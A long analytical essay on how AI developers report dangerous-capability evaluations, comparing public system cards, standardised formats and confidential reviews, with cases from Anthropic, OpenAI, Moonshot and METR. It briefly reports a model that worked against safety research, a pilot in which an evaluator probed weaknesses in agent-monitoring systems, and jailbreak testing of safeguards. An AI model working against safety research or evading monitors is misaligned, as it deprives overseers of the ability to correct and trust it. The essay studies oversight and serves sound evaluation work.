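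AI companies find a similar gap internally. OpenAI reported in November that its models do worse on tasks from its employees than on METR's original tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates that 80 percent time horizons based on METR's data are 33 times longer than those OpenAI finds internally and 41 times longer than Google's. These ratios are uncertain, because Naam inferred the longer horizons from a general capability index and some of the employees' tasks may have been impossible. But even if the ratio were only five, a buyer who planned around the public chart would greatly overestimate the length of tasks the models can complete reliably.

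### Skills that carry over to legitimate work

A high dangerous-capability score suggests that a model will be good at closely related legitimate work. Companies that want to find holes in their own software need much the same skill as attackers, and they can check each one the model reports. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* reports that Anthropic sees a similar overlap in biology, where skills that could help an attacker also support legitimate research.

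Dangerous-capability tests sometimes provide some evidence of reliability. Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in all 350 of its attempts at the Cybench hacking challenges, but Anthropic used only 35 challenges, each attempted ten times. Since models often succeed or fail consistently on a given task, it is safer to count 35 successes than 350. On that count, the model probably fails on less than about 8 percent of similar challenges. If it had succeeded on 350 different challenges chosen at random from the work a customer had in mind, its true failure rate on that work would almost certainly be below 1 percent. The 8 percent estimate also doesn't cover the work most businesses do, which is nothing like Cybench.

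The more a job differs from the test, the less customers can infer from the results about a model's reliability. Hong gave Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models real tasks from Epoch's own work. None of the six models met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

### Restrictions that came with Fable 5

Buyers can predict restrictions more confidently than reliability, because developers add them in response to dangerous capabilities. Claude Fable 5 came with several.

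Anthropic's filters check requests for signs of work on cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or advanced AI development, and for distillation, which means using one model's answers to train another. According to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, Fable 5 either refuses a flagged request or passes it to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 and notifies the user, depending on its setup.

Anthropic's figure of under 5 percent of sessions is an average across customers, so a drug company shouldn't expect it to apply to its own chemists. VKTR reports that most biology and chemistry requests went to Opus 4.8 at launch. A pharmaceutical buyer who chose Fable 5 for its biology scores would mostly have received an older model's answers.

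Some of the safeguards against distillation were invisible at first. VPNCentral's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5 as Its First Public Mythos-Class Model* cites a report that, after developers complained, Anthropic apologised and said it would tell users whenever it switched models. A hidden safeguard is worse for customers than a refusal because they can't tell whether the model or a filter caused a poor answer.

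Anthropic also began to keep all business traffic on the model for 30 days, including traffic sent through other companies' services. SecurityBrief Asia reports that the company wanted to detect attacks spread over many requests and reduce false alarms, and that it promised not to train new models on the data. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* warns buyers that safety monitoring is now closely tied to "potential government visibility". A law firm that has promised its clients not to store their documents elsewhere might have to rule out the model, however well it performs. Anthropic responded to such concerns in September with Fable 5.1. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports the company's claim that the safeguards released with Fable 5.1 can protect customers as well as a policy of keeping no data would.

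Customers who want fewer filters may have to prove their identity or be vetted. OpenAI required proof of identity from people who often used the riskier functions of GPT-5.3-Codex, and Anthropic offers Mythos 5 only to partners it has vetted. Approval may remove the filters in some fields but not others. Anthropic planned to give selected biologists a version of Mythos 5 without the biology and chemistry filters but with the cyber filters.

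A government can also restrict a model, which is how Fable 5's customers lost access to it for nearly three weeks in June. A company that depends on such a model needs a substitute ready, and its staff should test the substitute as carefully as the original.

### A lower hacking score as a selling point

In October, the Chinese developer Moonshot presented a lower hacking score as a merit. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that the company removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training data to limit misuse. This reduced the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 percent to 81 percent. The model was still far better at hacking than its predecessor, which had scored 33 percent.

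The cut may hurt legitimate users more than attackers. If the two scores are single-try success rates and attempts are independent, an attacker with three tries would succeed 99.3 percent of the time with the weakened model, compared with 99.9 percent before. A security team that relies on the first answer would see its failure rate double, from 9.5 to 19 percent. Attackers would lose more on the hardest tasks, where extra tries help less, but an average score doesn't show how the model does on those.

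Moonshot had a better reason than most developers to change the model itself. It published the weights in November, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), so people can run their own copies without Moonshot's filters. Gaps in the model's training remain in those copies, although a skilled user may be able to fill them with further training. The British AI Security Institute has warned that the growing cyber skills of open-weight models create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", according to The Decoder.

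For an ordinary business, Kimi K3.1 Pro therefore has the opposite advantages and drawbacks to Fable 5. A company that hosts the model itself keeps its own data and never has its requests rerouted, but Moonshot deliberately made the model somewhat worse at security work. Buyers also have to rely on Moonshot's figure for how much worse it is, because they can test the model that scored 81 percent but not the version that scored 90.5 percent, unless Moonshot releases it.

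### Do buyers use system cards?

There is little evidence of how corporate buyers use system cards, and most of it is indirect. Forrester, which advises companies on technology, summarised the Fable 5 launch for buyers in a table that covers access, price, safeguards and data retention. The table shows what one adviser thought its clients needed to know, but not what those clients read or whether it affected their purchases. The developers who complained about hidden safeguards cared about restrictions, but they were reacting to how the product behaved.

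Buyers have good reasons to skip much of a system card. It can run to more than 200 pages, and a success rate on simulated attacks is little help to an insurer that wants to use the model to process claims. The description of safeguards is probably more useful to most companies than the scores.

A buyer who needs to know whether a model is 99 percent reliable has to test it on the buyer's own work. Three hundred different tasks without a failure would be good evidence, because a model that failed 1 percent of the time would have only about a 5 percent chance of passing them all (0.99³⁰⁰). The tasks have to resemble the real workload, and the test has to include the same filters and settings employees will use.

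Such a test goes out of date quickly. On *Humanity's First Exam*, Claude Fable 5.1, released in September, gave 16 correct answers out of 16 only 50 percent of the time. Version 5.2, released in November, did so 74 percent of the time. The improvement was good for customers, but a company that had spent October testing version 5.1 would have had to repeat its tests on the new version.

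## The case for one standard report

Few people can rerun a developer's tests, so most readers depend on what the developer publishes. If a system card leaves out how many attempts a model had at each task, a bank may assume it had one while a security analyst assumes it had ten. They will then disagree about a fact the developer could have stated in a few words. Supporters of a standard report think gaps like this cause most of the disagreement over dangerous-capability results, and that one complete public format would reduce it.

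A shared format would also make omissions easier to spot, because readers of a system card would know which fields every developer had to fill in.

### What developers leave out

Developers often publish a high score on a dangerous-capability test and conclude that the model is safe enough, without explaining why the score supports that conclusion. Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, makes this complaint about OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. For example, OpenAI's o3 did so well on the first of four biology tests that OpenAI thought the test was becoming too easy, and o3 matched or beat human experts on the other three. OpenAI still concluded that its models were only "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. That may have been right, but OpenAI did not explain how it reached this conclusion or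 what score would have changed it.

A report that omits details of its method can mislead readers. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research skill, counting a single attempt. It later recalculated the score to allow several attempts, and the result was about 0.72.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) checked the reports on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro against 23 criteria. Sixteen of the criteria were met, fully or partly, by at least one report. No report met the other seven, which include giving a sample question, fully describing the elicitation, and saying what evidence would have led to a different conclusion.

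Two of their examples show how an omission can change what a result means. OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59 percent on a virology test, which suggests no progress. But OpenAI had used an easier version, in which the model picks one correct answer. When the test's makers required all the correct answers, o3 scored 44 percent and o1 scored 35. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts and found that the model beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly level with them on the others, although the experts had taken a harder version of one test.

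Some of this criticism is out of date. OpenAI's 2026 system card for GPT-6 Astra gives the number of questions, two ways of counting refusals and the source of the pass mark. But other reviews suggest that the problem persists. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that developers publish many evaluations but too little detail for outsiders to repeat them. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions. The average transparency score fell from 58 to 40 out of 100 in a year, though the researchers also changed the criteria, so the scores are not strictly comparable. No developer scored above a C+ for risk assessment in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026). That grade covers how well companies test their models as well as what they report.

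Developers organise their documents in different ways. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) found 947 different section names in the documentation for five leading models and 100 model cards from Hugging Face. Information about how to use a model appeared under 97 labels.

### A checklist for each test

STREAM, the standard proposed by McCaslin and colleagues, has 28 criteria, some of them alternatives for different kinds of test. They cover the threat a test addresses, how the testers built and graded it, how they elicited the model's abilities, how the model and people each performed, and what the developer concluded. A report earns half a point for meeting a criterion's minimum requirements and a full point for meeting all of them.

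One criterion addresses Stein-Perlman's complaint. For half a point, a developer must say whether a score could be strong evidence that the model has or lacks a dangerous ability. For a full point, it must also give the score ranges that would count as evidence, justify them, and say whether it chose them before running the test. McCaslin and colleagues give a sample answer for a laboratory troubleshooting test on which science undergraduates score 60 percent. A model that scores below 60 percent almost certainly lacks expert skill, but a higher score is only minor evidence of it, because answering multiple-choice questions is much easier than helping in a real laboratory. A reader who doesn't know this could easily give a high score as much weight as a low one.

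Developers get no credit for facts that readers would have to look up elsewhere, such as human scores in the paper that introduced the test. Including these facts should not add much work. The researchers wrote sample answers and found that they could meet many criteria in only a few sentences.

So far, STREAM covers only chemical and biological benchmarks, not cyberattacks or studies of how much a model helps real people, although McCaslin and colleagues think it would be fairly easy to extend to other subjects. It also grades the reporting, not the model. A developer could get full marks for honestly describing a badly designed test of a dangerous model, so an investor would be wrong to treat a high STREAM score as a safety rating.

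### Two scores for every model

*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers should publish results both with and without safeguards. Either score alone can mislead, because the right decision about a release depends on both.

| | Model refuses dangerous requests | Model often complies |
|---|---|---|
| **Lacks dangerous abilities** | Probably safe to release, even as downloadable weights | Probably safe for now, but the next model will need better safeguards |
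| **Has dangerous abilities** | Possibly safe as a restricted online service | Unsafe to release until the safeguards improve |

The researchers tried this on four models. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they estimated ability with about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions mild enough for the models to answer. They then turned some questions into 39 openly dangerous requests and counted how often each model complied. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o showed similar knowledge, scoring 70 to 75 percent, but GPT-4o complied with half of the dangerous requests, while o1 complied with 10 to 15 percent. With only 39 requests, GPT-4o's rate has a margin of error of about 16 percentage points, too small to explain the gap.

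*Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025), a plain-language account by the same researchers, applies illustrative cut-offs of 60 percent for knowledge and 20 percent for compliance. By those standards, GPT-4o needed stronger safeguards, while o1 looked safe enough to offer online. With a knowledge cut-off of 80 percent, all four models might be suitable for release. Readers with the same data can therefore reach opposite conclusions if they disagree about how much ability is acceptable.

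When Bowen and colleagues reviewed company practice, OpenAI had published results for versions of o1 with safeguards and versions that rarely refused. Anthropic had reported only on versions of its Claude 3 and 3.5 models that rarely refused, and Google had tested Gemini 1.5 only with safeguards, so Anthropic's and Google's results were not directly comparable. The researchers also want developers to report how well their safeguards resist attempts to bypass them.

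A regulator has good reason to ask for both scores, even if a model cannot help make a weapon. A developer could object that it needs only one good argument for safety, and that such a model's refusals hardly matter. The researchers answer that testing refusals now shows whether the safeguards will be ready for a more capable model. The refusal score is still less urgent for a weak model.

### One record, two views

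A single report can serve both officials and researchers, who need different amounts of detail, by showing the same record in two ways. Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues (2026) take this approach in *Evaluation Cards*. They drew 730 recommendations from 52 papers on AI evaluation, interviewed 12 people who produce or use results, and used what they learned to build a public website. The site collects published scores automatically, so developers don't have to fill in another form.

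The software first identifies which names refer to the same model or test. It then traces each score to a specific measurement. For instance, GPT-5's reported score of 0.994 on the mathematics benchmark MATH is its accuracy on the advanced questions in one version of that benchmark. Finally, it checks whether someone could repeat the test, how complete the documentation is, who reported the score, and whether other sources agree.

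The research view lists each missing setting by name. The summary view, meant for policymakers and other non-specialists, shows a plain-language statement that nobody has documented how the testers prompted the model. It also has short notes on what a benchmark measures, its main caveat and its intended use. The site leaves missing details blank instead of estimating them. The EvalEval Coalition, which runs the project, treats "every absent field as a claim not made".

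Ghosh and colleagues used the system to examine about 102,000 results for 5,816 models.

| What they measured | Result |
|---|---|
| Result entries that lack at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test | 96.5% of 50,461 |
| Share of the desired documentation available for the median benchmark | 10.7% |
| Pairs of a model and a benchmark with scores from only one party | 98.2% of 49,865 |
| Groups of scores from several organisations that differ by more than the 5% limit | 51.9% of 181 |

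The 96.5 percent figure includes every entry with at least one blank, so it sounds worse than it is. The missing details are usually the maximum length of the model's answer and the temperature, which controls how random the answers are. The software may also have missed some details that were published elsewhere.

In most of the cases behind the 98.2 percent figure, the only source for a score was an outsider, not the developer. Developer-only results were most common for tests of AI agents, at 15.1 percent, compared with 0.8 percent for safety benchmarks. Whether the source is an outsider or the developer, readers have no second score to compare with the first.

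The most worrying finding comes from a much smaller sample of 180 model-benchmark pairs for which both the developer and an outsider had reported results. The outsiders supplied 16.6 percent of the basic details on average, and the developers supplied none. But the collection consists largely of general benchmarks, so these figures are better evidence of the field's reporting in general than of its reporting on biology or hacking tests.

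### A vague result rewritten

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 included a test on three simulated networks, or "ranges". Stein-Perlman points out that Anthropic treated such tests as key indicators of catastrophic risk, yet reported only that Opus 4 generally did better on each of them than an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, which had already passed two of the three. The example below uses invented figures to show what a full entry for such a test might look like.

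| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Without human help, the new model can sometimes take over a small, undefended network. It never took over the largest network in the test. |
| Threat | Criminals with little technical skill who attack small organisations |
| Version tested | The release model, with refusals removed and all filters off |
| Conditions | Standard hacking tools, 20 attempts per network, up to 10 million tokens per attempt, nobody defending |
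| Results | Network A: 16 of 20 (older model: 12). Network B: 9 of 20 (older model: 5). Network C: 0 of 20 (older model: 0), though the new model got further. |
| Results with safeguards on | 0 of 60 with plain requests, and 6 of 60 after testers spent two days looking for jailbreaks |
| Uncertainty | The true success rate on Network C could be as high as 14 percent. The improvement on A and B could be chance. More tokens might raise every score. |
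| Rule set before the test | One success on Network C would put the model over the developer's threshold. |
| Does not follow for investors | That customers will pay for this skill, or that the product on sale has it |
| Does not follow for regulators | That the model cannot take over a large network, or that the safeguards would stop a patient attacker |
| Does not follow for customers | That the model will succeed 80 percent of the time on their own networks, or do other work reliably |

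Anthropic's sentence would be true of this model, but it would also be true if the model had taken over Network C every time. An investor could read it as a breakthrough and an official as routine progress.

The uncertainty row matters most to the official. A model with a true success rate of 14 percent would fail 20 times in a row about 5 percent of the time, so zero successes in 20 attempts does not rule out that rate. An attacker who made ten independent attempts at that rate would have a 78 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

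The developer would need to run many more attempts to show that the model can't take over Network C, or the developer could apply a precautionary label instead. The investor should look at the comparison with the older model. On Networks A and B together, the new model succeeded in 25 of 40 attempts and the older one in 17, a difference of 20 percentage points with a margin of error of about 21 points.

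STREAM already asks for most of these facts, and the row on safeguards comes from Bowen and colleagues' proposal. The last three rows are new. They take little space and correct the mistakes each group is most likely to make.

### Details that could help attackers

To judge a test, an outside expert needs to know which prompts and tools brought out the model's best performance, but an attacker would want to copy them. Reed and colleagues suggest this risk as one reason no developer fully described its elicitation. Another is that the methods may be commercially valuable.

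McCaslin and colleagues would let a developer leave out hazardous details if it gives them to an independent body, such as a government institute, and prints that body's statement in the report. A developer can also publish a sample question with the pathogen's name and the critical steps blacked out, which still shows readers how difficult the test is. If full publication is too risky, Bowen and colleagues would accept a public statement of whether the model crossed a threshold, as long as the government gets the full results.

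These precautions are sensible, but they give up part of the original idea. If the public learns only that a model crossed a threshold, people will again have to guess what that means and trust whoever saw the rest.

Security doesn't explain most of the omissions, however. An attacker gains almost nothing from knowing the number of attempts, the margin of error or how well human experts did. The entry above contains no prompt, software flaw or attack method.

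### Whether anyone reads a complete report

*Impact Assessment Card* (Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the few experiments on how readers handle different formats. The 235 participants were AI developers, compliance experts and members of the public. Each read about two hypothetical systems, a supermarket checkout that recognises faces and a camera that reads licence plates. One system was described in a full report and the other on a short card with much the same content. Participants had to write an email supporting or opposing each system.

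Two of the researchers graded the emails without knowing which format the writer had used. Emails based on the card averaged 3.33 out of 5, compared with 2.12 for those based on the report. People also finished faster with the card. Compliance experts took about seven and a half minutes instead of ten.

This is good evidence that length hinders readers, but the grading may have favoured the card because it gave marks for mentioning risks and mitigations, which the card set out side by side. The researchers did not test whether readers understood the facts correctly. Some participants also found the card too short on detail for a serious decision. In an earlier study that Bogucka and colleagues describe, non-experts found short documents about AI models easier to understand but trusted the AI slightly less after reading them.

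Two smaller studies support the complaint about clarity. Participants in *RiskRAG* (2025) gave a structured risk report 4.17 for explaining risks in an easy way and a standard model card 3.75. The experts interviewed for *Interactive Model Cards* (2022) all doubted that an analyst without their training would understand such a card or know what to do with it.

More information doesn't always lead to better decisions, even when people read it. In *When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026), people decided over ten rounds whether to hand a task, such as spotting fake hotel reviews, to one of ten AI systems, some of them bad. People who were told how accurate each system was, but not how good its data was, chose better, though the improvement was smaller when bad systems were common. People who were told both avoided the bad systems but were too cautious with the good ones. They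 handed over only about 58 percent of their decisions to systems that were right 90 percent of the time, and lost about 20 percent compared with handing over everything.

These experiments favour a short summary on top of a full record, as in Evaluation Cards. But Ghosh and colleagues' only evidence on how people use the Evaluation Cards site so far is favourable comments from interviews, and they plan a systematic study. None of the experiments used dangerous-capability results. In a better test, researchers would give investors, officials and corporate buyers the same hacking result, presented as a vague sentence, a short card or a full entry. They would then ask them factual questions, such as whether the product on sale can do what the tested version did.

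### Selective quoting after full disclosure

Medicine has reporting guidelines like those McCaslin and colleagues want for AI, but researchers still present disappointing results as successes. *Level and Prevalence of Spin in Published Cardiovascular Randomized Clinical Trial Reports* covers 93 reports of heart trials whose main result was not statistically significant. In 48 percent of them, the abstract's conclusion made the treatment look better than the main result justified. One common method was to stress a favorable secondary result, much as a sales team might quote the best of several scores.

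This kind of spin can influence experts. *‘Spin’ in published biomedical literature*, a review, describes an experiment in which cancer researchers read abstracts with or without spin. Those who read the versions with spin thought the treatment was more beneficial, although the size of the effect was very uncertain.

A system card can also disclose bad news without making it prominent. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* discusses a British government test in which Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to work against safety research. Anthropic included the result, but the analysts thought it did so quietly, under a reassuring headline. A standard format could help by giving every result the same prominence, as long as it also covered the summary at the front.

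A developer can also choose which tests to report. McCaslin and colleagues grade each test that appears in a report, so a company could describe five reassuring tests perfectly and leave out a sixth. To close that gap, developers would have to list every dangerous-capability test they ran on a model, including those they abandoned, and explain why they left any out of the report.

With one standard report, a developer could still quote "16 of 20" to a buyer and "0 of 60" to an official. But the buyer, the official or a journalist could find both numbers in the same public entry, which makes selective quoting riskier, provided someone checks.

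## The case for separate reports and venues

A single public report can contain only what is safe to show its most dangerous reader. If a developer finds a new way to break an encryption system, the report has to omit the method because criminals will read it, so the officials who must respond don't get the method either. A separate report for officials can include the method, while the public still gets the same cautious version.

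Different audiences need different evidence. An official deciding whether to block a release may need to watch an attack succeed, but a bank choosing an AI model does not. Developers may also disclose more in private. In Ding's model, laboratories reported more of their dangerous findings when they could report them without alerting a rival.

Brundage and colleagues add that much of the important evidence is legitimately confidential and takes an expert to interpret. Companies already show secrets to financial auditors, potential buyers and the security testers they hire. In many industries, an auditor examines private records and publishes a conclusion that others can rely on.

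### Who sees what, and who can check it

Where a developer reports a result affects who can use the evidence and who can catch a mistake.

| Venue | Who sees it | When | Who can check it | How people could abuse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public system card or risk report | Anyone, including rivals and attackers | Usually at release or later | Any expert, but mostly from what the developer published | The developer omits bad results or exaggerates for publicity |
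| Confidential report to a regulator or outside reviewer | A few named people | Often before the public | Those people, as far as their access allows | The developer picks a friendly reviewer or redacts embarrassing facts |
| Classified briefing | Officials with clearance and some company staff | Often before the public | Government experts | Officials favour or punish a company without showing their evidence |
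| Prospectus and later investor filings | Anyone, once the company publishes them | Before a share sale, then at regular intervals | Regulators, and courts if someone sues | The company hides a known problem in a long list of possible ones |

These venues overlap. For example, anyone can read Anthropic's prospectus, although the SEC had a confidential draft almost five months before the public did.

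Outsiders are least able to object to what happens in classified venues. They can't argue, for example, that the US government has set the threshold on its secret hacking benchmark too high or too low. But a classified briefing is the only venue in the table where a developer could safely demonstrate a working attack on a system that millions of people still use.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

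Anthropic's August 2026 risk report has a redacted public version and a fuller internal one. METR read the internal version and, in October, published a review of the section on misalignment. In that section, Anthropic argues that the models it had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* as "relatively lightweight". They used only the internal report and lacked the employee-like access that Anthropic later promised to outside evaluators. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. METR made only minor changes in response to the company's comments.

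METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because it trusted their alignment training or Anthropic's safeguards. The reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

How long the "low" rating will last depends on why METR agreed with it. Good safeguards might also protect people from the next model, but a model's limited ability offers no protection once a more capable one arrives. An investor who hears only that METR agreed could easily assume that the rating also applies to Anthropic's future products.

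The internal version also included examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public. After reading them, METR thought Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Supporters of separate channels can fairly say that an expert saw the private evidence and warned everyone else, but the episode also shows that the public version alone left too favourable an impression.

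A reviewer can also add evidence that the developer left out. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report. It agreed that the risk was very low, but said it would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone. METR's own tests of Claude Opus 4.6 helped persuade it, as did the lack of public reports that the model had automated research in any key field. METR also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no".

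### Audits and evaluators inside the company

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels to show how much confidence an audit can support. Auditors at the lower levels rely heavily on what the company tells them and can judge little beyond a particular system, while those at higher levels take less on trust and examine the whole organisation. At level 4, an auditor could rule out any deception by the company that would change the conclusions.

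The proposal recommends level 1, the best of current practice, for frontier AI in general, and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. METR's October review would be near the bottom of this scale because it relied on a document Anthropic wrote.

Brundage and colleagues propose that the company's board and executives, and sometimes regulators, get the full audit report, while everyone else gets a summary or a redacted version. The report would list the assumptions behind each finding, and the finding would lapse when those assumptions stopped being true. This would help investors who might otherwise treat a July rating as permanent. To keep auditors independent, the proposal would have them disclose financial ties, wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs, and work under standard terms so that companies can't shop around for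 a lenient auditor. A new body, modelled on the one that supervises US accounting firms, could revoke an auditor's accreditation.

Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, propose putting evaluators inside the company, with access similar to that of employees who do the same kind of work. They list four options for how much the public learns:

- **No information.** Readers don't know that a review took place, so the company can ignore an unfavourable one without anyone noticing.
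- **A statement that a review occurred.** Readers learn that somebody looked, and the company may get credit for that whatever the reviewers found.
- **A summary report.** Readers get the main findings but can't easily judge whether the evidence supports them.
- **A detailed report.** Readers get the scope, findings, evidence, limitations and any recommendations that the company has not yet addressed.

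Charnock and colleagues recommend a detailed report at least every three months. The developer could redact sensitive information, but not findings just because they made it look bad. The evaluators would keep editorial control and tell readers whether any redaction mattered to their conclusions. They would take serious or unresolved concerns to the company's board or another oversight body and, if that failed, to the government.

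The two pilots so far were much smaller. In March, one METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its internal AI agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. In the summer, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the attack on Hugging Face. They could not question the model involved or examine the infrastructure data directly, and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

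*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) answers "No." METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw under the independence rules for accountants, that it has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has.

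The complaint about authority is the hardest to answer. METR has criticised Anthropic in public, which is decent evidence that Anthropic doesn't control its judgments, but the October review appeared only because Anthropic chose not to veto it. Illinois has partly addressed this problem with SB 315, a law that requires large developers to hire an outside auditor every year to check that they comply.

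### The encryption findings of December 2026

In their joint statement of December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI said they had separately found the weaknesses in current cryptography while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026). The companies told the US government first and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when".

They withheld their methods, the names of the affected algorithms and the exact dates of the discoveries. They said the weaknesses had always existed and were not an immediate threat to the public. The newer US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to withstand quantum computers, are unaffected. Both companies will move their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned.

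The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) describes two notices that federal officials issued on December 2. In one, the National Security Agency (NSA), writing alone, called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". In the other, the NSA and two other federal bodies said they saw no immediate and widespread threat. Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two. Both could be true of a serious weakness that few people yet know how to exploit, but readers had to infer that themselves.

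Secrecy about the December findings themselves was easy to justify, because the weaknesses affect cryptography in use and publishing the methods before people had replaced it would have helped attackers. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* had openly described two attacks found with Claude Mythos Preview, but neither affected a system in use. One was on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and the other was on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher.

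A confidential channel also works well for checking some kinds of attack. Anyone with the code for a complete attack like the one on HAWK can run it and see whether it recovers secret keys, according to *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog. A method that only speeds up an attack is harder to confirm. A computer-checked proof helps, but an expert still has to check that it proves the right statement. Britain's cybersecurity agency, which US officials had briefed, confirmed that the December discovery was new and valid, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). The public can't repeat that check, but it no longer has to rely only on the companies and one government.

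Most customers got enough information to act, since they were supposed to move to the new standards no matter which algorithm was weak. But a hospital that can replace only a tenth of its systems this year would want to know which ones to replace first.

Investors got much less information, because the companies did not say whether their findings affect the elliptic-curve mathematics that Bitcoin uses to prove that an owner has authorised a payment. The Rupture Brief reports that bitcoin rose from about $43,300 to nearly $44,700 around the time of the joint statement, then lost the gain by mid-afternoon. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes markets rattled by a week of conflicting warnings.

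Telling bitcoin's owners that it was safe might have been risky even if it was true. Only a few families of algorithms protect most internet traffic, so each one the companies ruled out would have helped attackers narrow their search. The companies could still say the post-quantum standards were safe because they wanted everyone to switch to them.

### How separate venues can go wrong

AI developers have a reason to tell different audiences different things. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes OpenAI and Anthropic trying to persuade Wall Street that their businesses are growing fast while assuring governments that their models are not unacceptably risky.

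The public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report differ, though neither contains an obvious lie. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares their estimates of how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that the speed-up was "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below 2 and thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

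Using the private figures, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Nobody can measure research speed precisely enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2, so the public wording made an uncertain estimate look like a clear answer. The difference also matters for Anthropic's early warning threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe was low but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed that threshold.

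The public can't settle the question, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives the company's reason, which was to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a legitimate reason for secrecy, but it is also convenient here, because the evidence that AI is speeding up research is bound to be what competitors would most like to have.

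People who know about a finding early can also trade on it. The companies made their cryptographic discoveries "in recent months", so some employees and officials knew well before December 2. Insider-trading law covers company shares but applies less clearly to bitcoin. The STOCK Act of 2012 confirms that the law applies to federal officials. The price movements don't show that anyone traded on early knowledge, since rumours had been circulating for days.

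Because Anthropic won't say exactly when it made its discovery, investors can't tell whether it already knew when it published its prospectus on October 26. Even if it did, a court might not consider the finding important to the value of the shares, but shareholders need the date to judge whether the prospectus should have mentioned it.

Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's Hugging Face investigation, thinks outsiders need the evidence as well as the conclusions. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Cotra argues that talk of auditing is premature because companies rarely make safety claims precise enough to verify, and scientists have no settled way to measure the risk of losing control of AI. Publishing the evidence would let other scientists help develop standards. It would also help rival companies copy safety methods that work, since legal and social barriers make it hard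 for them to share details privately.

Cotra also argues that people need to see the evidence in order to judge the evaluators. A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose readers think there is a 10 percent chance that a developer's "low risk" rating is wrong. A strict reviewer endorses 95 percent of correct ratings and 10 percent of wrong ones. After an endorsement, the chance that the rating is wrong falls to

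(0.1 × 0.1) ÷ (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.95) = 1.2 percent.

A friendly reviewer who endorses 90 percent of wrong ratings would leave the chance that an endorsed rating is wrong at 9.5 percent, so the endorsement would be nearly worthless. Readers who see only the verdict can't tell which kind of reviewer gave it.

Cotra accepts that protecting trade secrets will require some redactions. Full openness is harder to justify for the cryptographic findings, because the evidence could itself be used in an attack. Her argument is much stronger for subjects such as the quality of a company's monitoring, where much of the evidence would be of little use to an attacker.

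### Keeping the versions consistent

A developer could write one complete record of each test and base every later version on it. It would publish a cryptographic hash of the record so that any later change could be detected, as Anthropic did for software flaws it had not made public. Hashing each line separately would let the company reveal one result later and prove that it was in the original. It would have to add a random number to each line first, or anyone could work out a short entry such as "12 of 20" by trying every possible score.

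The sealed record could stay on the developer's own computers, so there would be no second copy for spies to steal. A court or reviewer who later obtained the record could use its hash to check that nobody had changed it. But the hash can't show that the record was true or complete when the developer wrote it.

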